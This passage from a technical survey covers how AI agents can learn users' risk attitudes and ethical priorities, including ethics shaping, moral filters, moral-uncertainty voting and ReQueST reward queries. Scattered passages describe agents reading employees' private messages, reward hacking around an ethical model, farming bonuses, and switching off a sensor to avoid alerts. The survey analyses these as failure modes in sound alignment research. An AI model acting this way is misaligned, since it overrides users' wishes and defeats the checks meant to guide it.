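Liu and colleagues also prove that the method converges on the true candidate as long as the user's choices are better than random. But with 19 candidates, 1% random exploration and a user who is right 90% of the time, their 95% guarantee becomes useful only after roughly 200 billion questions, because it relies only on the random exploration in step 2. The practical case for the method therefore rests on the simulations, which needed far fewer questions.

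When the true risk metric was missing from the list, the method settled on a similar one. For example, it classified a simulated user who averaged over the worst 5% of cases as averaging over the worst 10%. Liu and colleagues count this as a success, and for many portfolios it may be. But for a 1% chance of losing 900, the average loss is 180 over the worst 5% of cases and only 90 over the worst 10%. If avoiding the gamble cost 120, this user would want to pay and her agent would refuse. The agent would also be almost certain that it had understood her, since the probability of the wrong candidate approaches 1. A high probability means only that the candidate fits better than the others on the list, and an agent that took it as certainty would see no value in asking her anything else.

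A more general limitation of the family is that doubling every cost doubles every option's score, so the ranking stays the same whether the user is risking $10 or $10,000. Clatterbuck and colleagues report that people choosing between lotteries with real payoffs became more risk averse as the stakes rose. An agent would have to elicit such a person's attitude to risk at stakes similar to those of the decisions it would make.

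For the second half of the method, Liu and colleagues add a neural network that predicts the whole range of possible losses, so that the agent can minimise any risk metric in the family. They trained it to trade an index of American shares. As expected, an agent that minimised the average of the worst 5% of losses bought in fewer situations than one that used the worst 10%. They tested the two halves separately, and all the users in the elicitation experiments were simulated. Real people might tire well before the hundredth portfolio, and Liu and colleagues list fatigue as one cause of noisy answers.

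### Should the agent copy the user or offer a menu?

Clatterbuck and colleagues question whether an agent should try to learn an individual's risk attitude so precisely. They contrast a *proxy*, which represents its user and takes the risks she would take, with an *off-the-shelf tool*, whose developers set its risk attitude in advance. The user picks such a tool from a menu, much as savers choose between pension funds. They cite an investment menu in which a conservative portfolio would have turned $10,000 into about $390,000 between 1970 and 2014, with a maximum loss of 14%, and an aggressive one would have made $892,000, with a maximum loss of 44%. The menu has no all-share portfolio because the experts who designed it excluded options they considered unreasonable.

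Part of the disagreement is about why risk attitudes matter. Suppose a financial adviser secretly gambles a cautious client's retirement savings and wins. The client has lost nothing if her caution is only a strategy for getting money, but if she minds the gamble itself, she has lost something despite being richer. The second view favours a proxy, as does any task in which the agent speaks for the user, such as writing her emails. The first view leaves room for a tool that uses a better strategy than the user's. For instance, someone who plays safe with every investment may retire with much less than she wanted, so her attitude to this month's losses conflicts with her attitude to poverty in old age. Even a proxy needs limits, since few people would want a self-driving car to copy a reckless owner.

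Economists often measure risk preferences with a list of paired lotteries, such as the one Holt and Laury published in 2002. The safer option pays $2.00 or $1.60, the riskier one pays $3.85 or $0.10, and the chance of the higher amount in each rises from 10% to 100% down the list. A risk-neutral person chooses the safer option four times and then switches. Between 56% and 81% of people switched later, depending on the study condition, which is a sign of risk aversion.

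Clatterbuck and colleagues advise against calibrating agents with questions like these. People were more risk averse when Holt and Laury paid out real money than when the choices were hypothetical, and higher stakes made them more cautious only when the money was real. People also appear more risk averse when selling lotteries than when buying them. Different methods even rank the same people differently from most to least cautious. This is probably the most serious problem for an agent, because a simple correction might reconcile the methods if their rankings agreed.

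More direct questions seem to work better. Dohmen and colleagues surveyed about 22,000 Germans and found that people's ratings of their own willingness to take risks estimated their general attitude fairly reliably. Reports of smoking, traffic offences, choice of job and moving home were informative too, and these answers predicted risk-taking in experiments with real payoffs. Clatterbuck and colleagues therefore suggest asking users to rate themselves from 0 to 10 and sorting them into five classes. An agent would get a user in the most cautious class to the airport six hours before an international flight, and a user in the least cautious class one hour before. The agent could then adjust to a user in one domain, such as travel, without applying the same adjustment to her health or savings.

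They predict that such classes may outperform learning alone, but they did not build agents to compare the two. There are several reasons to doubt the prediction or limit its scope.

A rating of 3 out of 10 helps to rank users, but the agent can't tell from it whether this user would pay $60 or $600 to avoid a 1% chance of losing $5,000. Someone has to turn the rating into a decision, and in the five-class scheme that is mostly the developer. Reports of past behaviour also don't distinguish between the three explanations for the insurance payment. For example, a smoker may enjoy risk, underestimate the danger, or like cigarettes very much.

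General ratings also hide how a person's attitude to risk differs between areas of life. Dohmen and colleagues found correlations of about 0.5 between people's risk attitudes in different areas, so knowing someone's attitude to risk in driving would account for only about a quarter of the variation in attitudes to risk with money. Past behaviour within the relevant area would be better evidence, but a server owner has no record of choosing between leaks and outages.

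Not all the evidence favours self-reports. Clatterbuck and colleagues cite a 2014 review, also by Holt and Laury, that found little evidence that lottery choices explain the risks people say they take in life. This fits poorly with Dohmen's finding that self-reports predict behaviour in experiments. Even if the two measures disagree, that doesn't show which one is wrong.

The objection to lotteries is strongest when they are abstract and hypothetical. An agent can instead ask about a decision it is about to make, whose result the user will live with. Liu, Liu and Wei's method can average out careless answers to such questions, but it can't correct an error that every answer shares, such as the effect of describing all outcomes as losses. A self-rating could supply the starting probabilities, and a few concrete questions could refine them. This is close to the mixture of methods that Clatterbuck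 and colleagues recommend.

However the agent learns the class, it must then act on it. Liu, Yang and Tam (2025), in *Evaluating and Aligning Human Economic Risk Preferences in LLMs*, tested whether language models' risk-taking fits an assigned persona and found that the models made reasonable decisions in simplified problems, which are a much easier test than a week of unsupervised work on a server.

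### When a cautious user refuses free information

Risk attitude also affects whether the user wants her agent to look for information. Good's proof that free information never hurts assumes that the person maximises expected utility. In 1988 Peter Wakker argued that people who don't maximise expected utility will sometimes prefer not to have such information, and in 2010 Buchak argued that this preference can be rational for a risk-averse person.

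Suppose a user's risk function squares probabilities, and there is a 2% chance that she needs the old files. Deleting them still gains 10 or loses 100. The risk-weighted value of deleting is −100 + 0.98² × 110 = 5.6, so she wants the agent to delete them. The agent could first check, at no cost, whether anyone has opened the folder recently. Suppose that out of 1,000 folders like this one, the user needs 20, and someone has recently opened 200, including 14 of the 20 she needs. The chance that she needs the folder is then 7% if someone has opened it recently and 0.75% if nobody has.

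At 7%, deletion is worth −100 + 0.93² × 110 = −4.9, so she would want the agent to keep the folder. At 0.75%, she would still want it deleted. Before the check, this plan gives her a 0.6% chance of losing 100, a 20% chance of getting nothing and a 79.4% chance of gaining 10. Its value is

−100 + 0.994² × 100 + 0.794² × 10 = 5.1

This is less than 5.6, so she would rather the agent delete the files without checking. The check would be worth zero to a risk-neutral user, who would delete at 7% as well.

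The check hurts the cautious user because it will change her mind in a way she disapproves of beforehand. When she considers all 1,000 possibilities together, saving 14 folders she needs does not make up for keeping 186 she doesn't. Once she knows her folder is one of the 200, she considers only those, so the danger looks larger.

A perfectly reliable answer avoids this problem because it lets her do at least as well in every possible case. Its value under risk-weighted utility is therefore never negative. In this example it is worth 4.0 to her, twice what it is worth to a risk-neutral user. Because she is cautious, she values a conclusive answer more than that user does and a weak clue less.

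Wakker's result can be read as an argument for expected utility, since it seems odd for a rational person to avoid free evidence. Buchak replies that evidence can mislead, and that someone may reasonably think the risk of being misled outweighs the chance of being helped. In the example, a recent visit to the folder is usually misleading, because the user doesn't need 93% of the opened folders.

Another reply is that she should make a plan before the check and stick to it. If she resolves to delete the folder whatever the agent finds, the check can neither help nor hurt her. Software can stick to such a plan more easily than a person can. But if the agent found that someone had opened the folder, it would then delete files that the user would tell it to keep if it asked her at that moment.

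## Learning ethical priorities and adding them to reward or exploration

A user's attitude to risk determines how much she would give up to avoid a bad outcome, but she may also object to some actions regardless of their benefits. Suppose the server agent could find out whether an alert is real by reading employees' private messages. One owner might think this reasonable in an emergency, while another might think it wrong even if it saved the customer database. If the agent's reward function covers only leaks and outages, the agent will read the messages whenever doing so helps prevent either.

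*Reward shaping* means adding terms to a reward function to steer what an agent learns. Designers often use it to speed up learning, for example by giving a robot small rewards for progress towards a distant goal. They can also use it to penalise actions that the original reward function ignores, but someone has to identify those actions first.

### Learning from what people normally do

Wu and Lin (2018), in *A Low-Cost Ethics Shaping Approach for Designing Reinforcement Learning Agents*, consider a robot that shops in a supermarket. Its designer can easily reward it for fetching the right items, but would struggle to list everything else a decent shopper does, such as helping a lost child or reporting a wet floor. Recordings of people going about their own business are much easier to collect than recordings of people doing exactly the robot's job well. Wu and Lin assume that most of what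 people do in these everyday recordings is ethical, whatever they are trying to achieve.

Their method, *ethics shaping*, turns the recordings into a human *policy*, which gives the probability of each action in each state:

P_H(a|s) ∝ C^Δ(a) × (1 − C)^(sum of Δ over the other actions)

Here Δ(a) is the number of times people took action a in state s, minus the average for all actions in that state. C is the designer's confidence that people choose well, which Wu and Lin set to 0.95. The method then compares this policy with the agent's own policy, P_Q, and adds a term to the reward for each action:

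- −c_n × D if the agent is more likely than people to take the action and people almost never take it (P_H is below a threshold τ_n)
- +c_p × D if the agent is less likely than people to take the action and people nearly always take it (P_H is above a threshold τ_p)
- 0 otherwise

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ P_Q ln(P_Q / P_H), which is zero when the two policies match and grows as they differ more. The designer chooses c_n and c_p to weight the penalties and bonuses.

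Suppose a robot can go round a baby on the floor or over it, and the only recorded person went round. The human policy then gives going round a probability of 95% and going over 5%. If the robot goes over the baby 80% of the time, D is 1.9. With c_n = 1 and τ_n = 0.1, the robot loses 1.9 each time it goes over. When it goes over only 10% of the time, the penalty falls to 0.02.

Wu and Lin tried the method in three simulations. In the first, a robot crosses a 10-by-10 room to fetch milk, earning 20 points for reaching the milk and losing 1 for each step before that. Sixteen babies are in the room, five of them crying, and the reward function doesn't account for any of them. With ethics shaping, the robot crossed fewer of the quiet babies and comforted more of the crying ones, and it took about as long to learn its way to the milk as it did without shaping. It also comforted more babies than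 the simulated people did, because it planned its route while they responded only to babies next to them.

In the second simulation, a car on a five-lane road receives a penalty of 20 for a collision and a reward of 0.5 for driving straight. Injured cats lie in some lanes. Ethics shaping greatly reduced the number of cats the car hit, without a significant change in collisions or total reward. In the third simulation, the car can pick up elderly people with dementia who are stranded in the traffic. With ethics shaping, it rescued more of them but earned slightly less reward because it had to change lanes. Wu and Lin report the best results from several settings, including different values of c_n and c_p, so a designer who could not tune the method against known ethical outcomes might do worse.

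### When the usual action is the wrong one

None of the three simulations tests the assumption that most behaviour is ethical, because Wu and Lin generated the human data themselves, using random movement with ethical rules. In the milk task, for example, the simulated people avoided quiet babies and comforted adjacent crying ones with 95% probability.

Ethics shaping also needs the stronger assumption that the most common action is acceptable in every state where people's behaviour was recorded, even if the majority is narrow. When C is 0.95, the formula multiplies the odds in favour of an action by 19 for each extra person who chooses it over another. Suppose 100 people come across someone who has collapsed in the street, and 55 walk on while 45 stop. The human policy then gives odds of 19¹⁰, or about six trillion to one, in favour of walking on, and an agent that stopped to help would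 incur a penalty. Setting C closer to 0.5 would weaken this effect, but the agent would still favour the majority's choice.

Wu and Lin recommend collecting data from people with many different aims, so that the biases of any one aim matter less. This doesn't help with habits most people share. If most owners of small firms put off security updates, an agent that learned from them would put them off too.

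Recordings can also reflect bad incentives. Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2021), in *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?*, labelled the morally significant events in 25 text adventure games, most of them from the 1980s, and examined expert players' routes through them. Of the actions that earned points, 17.2% were immoral. An agent might well learn from records of people with similar incentives, such as employees working towards a sales target, though people playing for points are not typical of people in general.

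In states that nobody has recorded, every Δ is zero and the human policy gives all actions the same probability. With sensible thresholds, the extra term is then also zero. So if the records contained no break-ins, ethics shaping would give the server agent no guidance during a real one.

### Why an ethical term has to change the best policy

In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell worked out which shaping terms leave the best policy unchanged. They are the same adjustments that prevent an observer from identifying a reward function uniquely from behaviour. Each state s has a number Φ(s), called its *potential*, and a move from s to s′ adds this to the reward:

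F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The discount factor γ is the amount by which each step of delay shrinks a reward. After the cancelling, every policy's total changes by the same amount, −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state. (If the task ends, the final state needs a potential of zero.)

Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that any other kind of shaping term changes the best policy in at least some environments. They discuss an accidental case in which a simulated cyclist received rewards for moving towards its goal but no penalty for moving away, so it learned to ride in circles.

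A term that preserves the best policy is ideal for speeding up learning but useless for ethics. Suppose a designer tries to protect a baby by giving its square a potential of −10. Without discounting, the robot loses 10 when it enters the square and gets 10 back when it leaves, so running over the baby doesn't change its total reward. The term can't break ties either, since Wu and Lin's room has 48,620 equally short routes to the milk and a potential-based term would add the same amount to all of them.

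An ethical penalty therefore has to be one that the agent doesn't get back, and it has to be large enough to change what the agent does. If each step subtracts 1 from the total reward and going over the baby saves two steps, a penalty of 1.5 leaves the robot's best route unchanged and a penalty of 3 makes it go round. By choosing the penalty, the designer decides how much of the task is worth giving up to avoid the harm, which is the priority the agent was supposed to learn from the user.

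Bonuses are riskier than penalties because an agent can collect them repeatedly. If the robot received a fixed bonus of 3 for reaching a crying baby, it could step away and back for a net gain of 1 each time and never fetch the milk. Wu and Lin limit this problem by stopping the bonus once the agent is as likely as the human policy to take the action.

### A penalty, a priority or a filter

Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik (2024) reviewed research up to the start of 2024 in *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics*. They listed 22 studies that changed the reward function and eight that changed the policy directly. They found that researchers usually compared an ethical agent with one that had no ethics. Such comparisons provide little evidence about which approach works best.

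Instead of adding a penalty, a designer can keep ethics as a separate objective that takes priority over the task. Manel Rodriguez-Soto and co-authors took this approach in a series of papers on a "public civility game", in which rubbish blocks an agent's way. The agent can throw the rubbish at another agent or take the time to put it in a bin. It should find the policies with the best ethical total, then choose the one that does best at the task. Suppose throwing the rubbish scores 18 for the task and −5 for ethics, using the bin scores 12 and 0, and standing still scores 0 and 0. The agent uses the bin, because that ties with standing still for the best ethical score and does better at the task.

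Rodriguez-Soto and co-authors then calculate a weight for the ethical score that makes an ordinary agent, which maximises a single sum, behave the same way. In this example any weight above 1.2 is enough, since 18 − 5 × 1.2 = 12. The minimum weight depends on the environment. If throwing the rubbish scored 30 for the task, the weight would have to be above 3.6.

Another option is to filter the agent's actions before it tries them. Hendrycks and colleagues compared filters with penalties in their adventure games. They took an existing game-playing agent and added a language model trained to recognise immoral acts from short descriptions. When the model's score for an action passed a threshold, the filter subtracted 10 from the agent's estimate of that action's value, which in practice banned it. The penalty instead subtracted 0.5 from the reward after the agent had acted. The researchers also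 tested both methods using their own labels, so the moral judgements were always right by their standard.

| Version of the agent | Harm to others per game | Share of the game completed |
|---|---|---|
| No moral model | 3.13 | 3.68% |
| Penalty, learned moral model | 2.15 | 3.68% |
| Filter, learned moral model | 1.90 | 3.64% |
| Penalty, researchers' labels | 1.26 | 3.64% |
| Filter, researchers' labels | 0.13 | 3.52% |

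The harm score adds up the immoral acts in an episode, each graded from 1 to 3. The filter with the learned model reduced it by 39%. The paper's text gives 64%, which doesn't match its tables. Most of the remaining harm came from errors in the moral model, since the same filter with the researchers' labels removed nearly all of it. On a difficult test of everyday moral judgements, the model was right only 63.4% of the time. Using its raw probabilities instead of a threshold led to more harm (2.42) and less progress (3.08%).

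The comparison between the filter and the penalty is less clear, because subtracting 10 is a much stronger intervention than subtracting 0.5. It is also hard to conclude that acting ethically doesn't reduce performance, because every agent completed less than 4% of the games. The expert players, who finished the games, had an average harm score of 14.12, and Hendrycks and colleagues note that further progress may require more immoral actions. A strict filter might make some of these games impossible to finish.

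The filter has a clear advantage during training because it can stop the agent before its first bad action, whereas an agent that learns from penalties has to commit the act to receive the penalty. Hendrycks and colleagues' filter reduced immoral actions throughout training. However, a penalty can depend on the action's consequences. Their filter received only a short sentence such as "I press the button", which might describe calling a lift or setting off a bomb.

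All three approaches depend on the ethical model, but its mistakes have different consequences. Suppose the server agent's model wrongly treats reading the server's own log files as an invasion of privacy:

- With a penalty of 5, the agent still reads the logs when it expects to gain more than 5 by doing so.
- If ethics has absolute priority, the agent won't read them as long as it has any option that the model rates even slightly better, though it may lose the whole database as a result.
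- With a filter, the agent never reads them. It therefore never gathers any experience that could show the ban was a mistake.

The model can also make the opposite mistake and miss a real violation, for example because the employees' messages are in a backup file with an uninformative name. None of the three approaches then stops the agent. Training can make this worse, because an agent that gains from reading messages will tend to find ways to read them that the model doesn't detect, which is a form of reward hacking. A larger penalty or a stricter priority would only increase the incentive to find such gaps.

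### Language models trained on moral rewards

More recently, Tennant and co-authors, in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents* (2024), trained language models with explicit moral rewards instead of human ratings. The models played the iterated prisoner's dilemma, a repeated game in which each player does better in any one round by betraying the other but both do badly if both betray. The reward can depend on the action, as with a penalty for betraying a partner who has just cooperated, or on the consequences, as with a reward based on the two players' combined winnings. The training made a model unlearn a selfish strategy, and the new behaviour carried over to some other simple games. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) cites findings that ethical constraints can make models easier for selfish opponents to exploit, so this training may have the same drawback.

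*MoralReason* (An and Du, 2025) uses written dilemmas instead of games. In one, the model has to decide whether to kill a wounded enemy soldier who cannot fight now but soon will. An and Du took 680 dilemmas on which human annotators had disagreed and asked another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, what a utilitarian, a deontologist and a virtue ethicist (who judges an action by the character it shows) would do. It answered that the utilitarian would kill the soldier and the other two would refuse.

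They then trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, separately for each theory, using 119 dilemmas on which the theories disagreed. For each dilemma the model wrote four answers, and the training made the better-scoring ones more likely. An answer earned:

- 3 for choosing the action that the theory favoured, −1 for choosing the other, and −3 if the choice was unclear
- 0.3 for each word on a list associated with the theory, up to a maximum of 2

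On 50 new dilemmas, the utilitarian model's score for following its theory rose from 0.207 to 0.964, and the deontological model's rose from 0.207 to 0.657. The virtue model didn't improve on its starting score of 0.586. An and Du rescale the agreement rates for the three theories so that they add up to 1, so the scores are not shares of correct answers and can exaggerate the differences. They also report each model's best score on the test dilemmas at any point in training, which tends to make the results look better. The deontological model peaked halfway through training and then got worse.

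The reward has two weaknesses. An and Du capped the points for keywords so that a model can't make up for a wrong choice by using the right vocabulary, but it can still earn up to 2 points for keywords that played no part in its decision. The reward also subtracts 3 points for an unclear answer and only 1 for a wrong one, so the model always scores higher by guessing than by leaving the question open. This might be a problem for an agent that should sometimes ask its user.

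Such models can also be trained without rewards. Lu, Chen and Hansen, in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025), calculated how a selfish player and a morally motivated player would each act in a version of the prisoner's dilemma, then trained GPT-4o to copy those choices.

In these experiments, the researchers chose the ethical theory. *Contextual Moral Value Alignment Through Context-Based Aggregation* (2024) comes closer to serving an individual user. It trained five copies of a language model, each with a different moral value as its reward, then trained another model to combine their answers according to a profile of the values that mattered. Someone still has to fill in the profile, and a user may not know how to rank her own values.

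### When the agent is unsure which theory to follow

If the agent isn't sure which ethical theory to follow, it could give each theory a *credence*, or degree of belief, and add up each action's scores under the theories, weighted by credence. Suppose diverting a trolley scores +4 under a theory with credence 0.6 and −5 under a theory with credence 0.4, while not diverting it scores 0 under both. The weighted sum for diverting is 0.6 × 4 − 0.4 × 5 = +0.4, so the agent diverts the trolley.

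Doubling all of the second theory's scores would not change what it recommends, but the sum would become 0.6 × 4 − 0.4 × 10 = −1.6, and the agent would not divert. The decision depends on how the two theories' scales compare, which neither theory determines. Ecoffet and Lehman (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, suggest that some theories may have no common scale.

They respond by letting the theories vote, with each theory's influence depending on its credence and not on the size of its scores. In *Nash voting*, each theory has a simulated voter, and every voter has the same budget to spend for or against actions. The agent multiplies each vote by the theory's credence and takes the action with the highest total. The voters learn by trial and error to spend their budgets to their own advantage.

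Ecoffet and Lehman tested this on small grid versions of the trolley problem. In one, the agent can push a large man in front of the trolley, divert it towards two people or do nothing. With ten people on the main track, the scores are:

| | Push the man | Divert | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | −1 | −2 | −10 |
| Deontological | −4 | −1 | 0 |

Diverting looks like a reasonable compromise because it is close to the best option for both theories. Nash voting never chose it, apart from minor training artefacts. Each voter spent its whole budget on its favourite option, so the theory with the higher credence won. For the same reason, the number of people at risk made no difference when the agent faced only one decision. When it faced two in a row, the voters saved some of their budget in case the second mattered more.

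*Variance voting* prevents this tactical behaviour by calculating the votes directly from the scores. For each theory, it subtracts the average score of the available actions from each action's score and divides the result by a measure of the scores' spread. It then weights these votes by credence and picks the action with the highest total. Doubling a theory's scores also doubles their spread, so the choice of scale doesn't affect the votes. If the choice in the table were the only one it faced, an agent using variance voting would divert the trolley for any credence in utilitarianism between about 23% and 88%. When the agent faces many situations, the method averages the spread over all of them, so a theory has more influence in situations where its scores differ more between actions.

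A drawback of variance voting is that options no theory favours can affect the result. Suppose the agent can only divert the trolley towards one person or let it hit ten. Under variance voting, it diverts the trolley if the credence in utilitarianism is above 50%. Now add a "doomsday" button, which Ecoffet and Lehman score at −300 for the utilitarian theory and −10 for the deontological one. Neither theory favours pressing the button, but its presence makes the utilitarian scores vary so much that the difference between one victim and ten becomes relatively small. The agent now diverts the trolley only if the credence is above about 77%. Similarly, giving the server agent a new command to wipe every customer record could change whether it cuts the service after an alert.

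A better voting rule cannot simply remove this flaw. Kenneth Arrow's 1950 theorem implies that no deterministic rule can always respect unanimous preferences and ignore irrelevant options unless one theory dictates every decision. Variance voting respects unanimous preferences, so irrelevant options can affect its result. Ecoffet and Lehman suspect, but do not prove, that Nash voting ignores irrelevant options but can violate unanimous preferences.

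They also mention asking people what to do in various situations and inferring a common scale from their answers, which suits an agent with a single user better. The server agent could ask the owner how long an outage she would accept to avoid reading her employees' messages. If her answer stayed the same over time, the agent would have an exchange rate between downtime and her employees' privacy.

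### Whether people repeat their moral answers

People often change their answers to difficult moral questions. In a 2024 study, Boerstler and co-authors asked people which of two patients should receive the only available kidney, and repeated some of the questions in ten sessions over two weeks. On average, people changed their answers to controversial cases around 10–18% of the time. The study had fewer than 50 participants, so Keswani, Cousins and colleagues ran a larger one (*Moral Change or Noise?*, 2025).

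The analysis covered answers from 404 people who completed three to five sessions. Each session had 60 pairs of imaginary patients, who differed in features such as the years of life they stood to gain, their number of dependent children, how much they used to drink and their record of violent crime. Six of the pairs appeared twice in every session, in a different order and layout each time. On average, people departed from their own usual answer in 6% to 20% of cases, depending on the pair. Choosing at random would have produced a rate of about 34–38%, so the rate for the least consistent pairs was more than half of what chance would give. People were more consistent when nearly every feature favoured the same patient.

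People are therefore least consistent on questions that force a trade-off between values, which are also the questions an agent most needs to ask. If a person's answers vary only because of noise, taking the majority of five independent answers to the same question would reduce a 20% error rate to about 6%. But if she has changed her mind, the majority may reflect her old view.

Keswani and colleagues found signs of both. Some people relied on fewer features as the sessions went on, perhaps because they were working out what mattered to them or because they were getting tired. Others kept changing how much weight they gave each feature, and models predicted their choices much less accurately. For one type of model, the error rate was 16 percentage points higher for people whose answers and apparent reasoning both shifted than for people who were stable in both. For most of the sessions used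 in training, predictions for the unstable group also got worse over time.

The study lasted only days, and members of the public made imaginary medical decisions, so it doesn't show how often a business owner would change her mind about her own server. But it suggests that an agent shouldn't treat one answer as permanent. Keswani and colleagues argue that researchers cannot tell from choices alone why someone changed her answer, and that future methods should also collect people's reasons. If the server agent noticed that the owner had reversed her view on private messages, it could show her both answers and ask which one she stands by.

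## Asking the user to judge behaviour that has not happened

Researchers wrote the kidney cases in advance and chose which features to vary. An agent that looks after a server has to write its own cases, and the most useful ones probably describe events that its records don't contain. ReQueST (reward query synthesis via trajectory optimization), an algorithm from Reddy and colleagues, generates cases like these as imagined trajectories. The user judges what happens in them, and the agent starts work only when she is satisfied with the resulting reward model.

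### How ReQueST works

1. Learn a model of the environment. One part generates plausible starting states. The other, the *dynamics model*, predicts the next state from the current state and an action. Both learn from data that someone has already collected.
2. Synthesise imagined trajectories.
3. Ask the user to label each step good, neutral or unsafe.
4. Train an *ensemble* of reward models on the labels. These are several neural networks that learn from the same answers but can still disagree about states unlike any the user has labelled.
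5. Return to step 2 and use the updated reward models to synthesise better questions, until the user is satisfied.
6. Deploy an agent that plans. It uses the dynamics model to predict where different sequences of actions would lead, starts on the one with the highest predicted reward, and soon plans again.

On the server, an imagined trajectory might start with an unfamiliar login at 2 a.m. The agent leaves the service running, so orders keep coming in, but the intruder copies 40,000 customer records. The owner labels the copying unsafe and the orders good. Because the events are imagined, no customer loses anything in the process.

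The agent can't plan with words, so each label has to stand for a number. If good is worth 1 and unsafe is worth −10, one unsafe step cancels out ten good ones. An outage and a leak also count equally if the owner labels both unsafe. With three labels, ReQueST can learn which outcomes she considers unsafe but not how she ranks them, and whoever picked the numbers has decided how many orders it takes to offset one unsafe step. Leike and Reddy describe the labels more generally as rewards, so a finer scale is possible, but then the owner has to supply the numbers she found so hard to write down.

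### Deciding what to imagine

Most possible trajectories would waste the user's time. ReQueST looks for the trajectory τ that maximises

J(τ) + λ log p(τ)

J is an *acquisition function*, the score an active learner uses to rank possible questions. It measures how informative the user's labels are likely to be. The probability p(τ) comes from the environment model and measures how realistic the trajectory is. The constant λ sets the weight given to realism. Because the models are neural networks, the algorithm can calculate how a small change to the trajectory would change the sum. It makes many such changes, each intended to raise the sum a little.

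Suppose a trajectory in which an intruder copies the database has J = 0.9 and log p = −30, and one with a few failed logins has J = 0.6 and log p = −10. With λ = 0.01, the break-in scores 0.6 and the failed logins 0.5, so the owner sees the break-in. With λ = 0.02, the scores are 0.3 and 0.4, so she sees the failed logins.

The realism term is meant to exclude impossible situations, such as a server that is both switched off and taking orders. But it also penalises rare events, which are the reason for asking about hypothetical behaviour. Setting λ to zero removes this bias, but the resulting trajectories may be impossible or make no sense to the user.

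ReQueST uses four acquisition functions and synthesises separate trajectories for each. The table's last column describes what Leike and Reddy's examples from a car racing game show once the reward model is trained.

| What the trajectory maximises | What it is for | What the car does |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement between the reward models | Getting labels where the models are least certain | Drives to the edge of the road and slows down |
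| High predicted reward | Exposing states that the reward model wrongly rates highly | Drives down the road and takes a turn |
| Low predicted reward | Adding possible unsafe states to the training data | Leaves the road as fast as it can |
| Novelty | Covering a wide range of states, whatever their predicted reward | Stays still |

Reward models that disagree can have the same average prediction as models that are all uncertain. Suppose two of four reward models put the probability that a step is unsafe at 95% and the other two put it at 5%. The average is 50%, and learning which pair is right would be useful. If all four put it at 50%, the average would be the same, but there would be no disagreement for a label to settle. One common measure of disagreement, the average Kullback–Leibler divergence of each model's prediction from their mean, is 0.71 bits in the first case and zero in the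 second.

Reddy and colleagues describe their acquisition functions as practical stand-ins for the value of information, which would be too hard to calculate for every possible trajectory. The function that looks for high predicted reward is perhaps the easiest to justify this way, because the agent plans to reach the states it rates highly. If the agent rates switching off the sensor as the best way to avoid alerts, this search can show the owner that trajectory, and she can label it unsafe before the agent has touched the real sensor.

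They do not treat low predicted reward as a proxy for the value of information. An agent already avoids the states it rates worst, so confirming that they are bad will seldom change its plans. Labels for these states still give the reward model clear examples of danger, and they can reveal that the agent has been avoiding something harmless.

### What the first experiments found

Reddy and colleagues tested ReQueST on recognising handwritten digits, crossing a two-dimensional map, and driving in the video game Car Racing. They made the starting states in the test different from those in training. In every experiment a program simulated the user, so the results don't show how well the method works with people who misread a question, get bored or change their minds.

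The agent has to reach a goal region on the map without entering a trap. In training it starts in the lower left corner, near the goal, and in the test it starts in the upper right, near the trap. The baselines adapted earlier methods, in which the user labels what an agent has actually done in the training environment. Such an agent quickly finds the goal and has no reason to explore further, so the user gets little chance to label the trap.

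ReQueST's reward model detected all the unsafe states, whereas the baseline agents failed 75% of the time. In Leike and Reddy's charts, the ReQueST agent's crash rate fell from about 90% to nearly zero as it asked more questions, and it reached the goal in roughly 60–80% of test runs. In the remaining runs it presumably wandered or stopped, which is safe but not very useful.

This result depends on the change of starting corner. When Reddy and colleagues trained and tested agents from the same starting states, ReQueST did no better than the baselines. That is reasonable, since real behaviour already covers the states such an agent will meet. ReQueST helps when the agent later meets a situation that did not arise in training, as the server agent would in its first real break-in.

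Hypothetical situations were also easy to generate on the map, because the researchers programmed its dynamics by hand instead of having ReQueST learn them, and each question covered a single step. In effect, the algorithm could put the agent anywhere on the map and have the user judge whether that was a bad place to be. Hypothetical digits were easy to generate for a different reason: the model that drew them had learned from images of all ten digits, so it never had to produce a kind it hadn't seen.

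Car Racing is harder because the agent sees only images. The agent has to visit as many patches of road as possible while staying off the grass. ReQueST used one neural network to turn compressed descriptions into pictures and another to predict how those descriptions change as the car moves. Its agent reached a reward of nearly 1,700, while the baselines stayed below 1,000.

Reddy and colleagues also ran ReQueST with only some of its four kinds of trajectory. Which kinds helped depended on the task and on how many labels the reward model already had. So no fixed mixture would suit every user, and the best mixture may change during a single round of questions. For example, trajectories chosen for high predicted reward can't expose much reward hacking until the reward model has learned to predict clearly higher reward for some behaviours than for others.

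The best value of λ also differed between tasks, probably because unrealistic trajectories do more harm in some tasks than in others. Every pair of coordinates on the map is a real place, so the user can label it correctly even if no sensible route leads there. An improbable picture from Car Racing may contain neither road nor grass, and the reward model would learn little about driving from its label. The quality of the environment model matters too, because p(τ) is only that model's estimate of how realistic a trajectory is. A designer would have to try several values of λ to find a good one for a new task, which is easy with a simulated user but tiring with a real one.

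### Where the environment model gets its data

ReQueST learns the reward function without entering unsafe states, but it first needs data to train a model of the environment. Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022) point out in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* that the original work collected this data through random exploration, which was potentially unsafe. Random exploration does no harm in a video game, but an agent that typed random commands into a live server to learn what they do might delete the customer database.

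Leike and Reddy answer that the data can also come from safe demonstrations by an expert. An administrator's ordinary logs would be an example. Leike and Reddy also chose an agent that plans, because it can use the dynamics model to foresee an unsafe state and avoid it. The user decides when the reward model is good enough to deploy.

Safe demonstrations make it possible to collect data, but they leave gaps in what the data covers. Suppose the logs contain hundreds of large database exports, all made by the owner's accountant, and no thefts. A dynamics model trained on these logs might predict that nothing much happens after a large export. The owner would then see an imagined trajectory in which a stranger copies the database and the next day is quiet, and she might well label it neutral. If she did, the reward model would learn something false about her preferences, even though she answered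 honestly.

None of the four acquisition functions would reliably detect this. The reward models may all rate the export as harmless, and the disagreement score doesn't measure whether the dynamics model is right. The deployed agent plans with the same dynamics model, so a consequence missing from the questions is also missing from its plans. The user's approval offers limited protection, because she judges the reward model on trajectories from the environment model that contains the gap.

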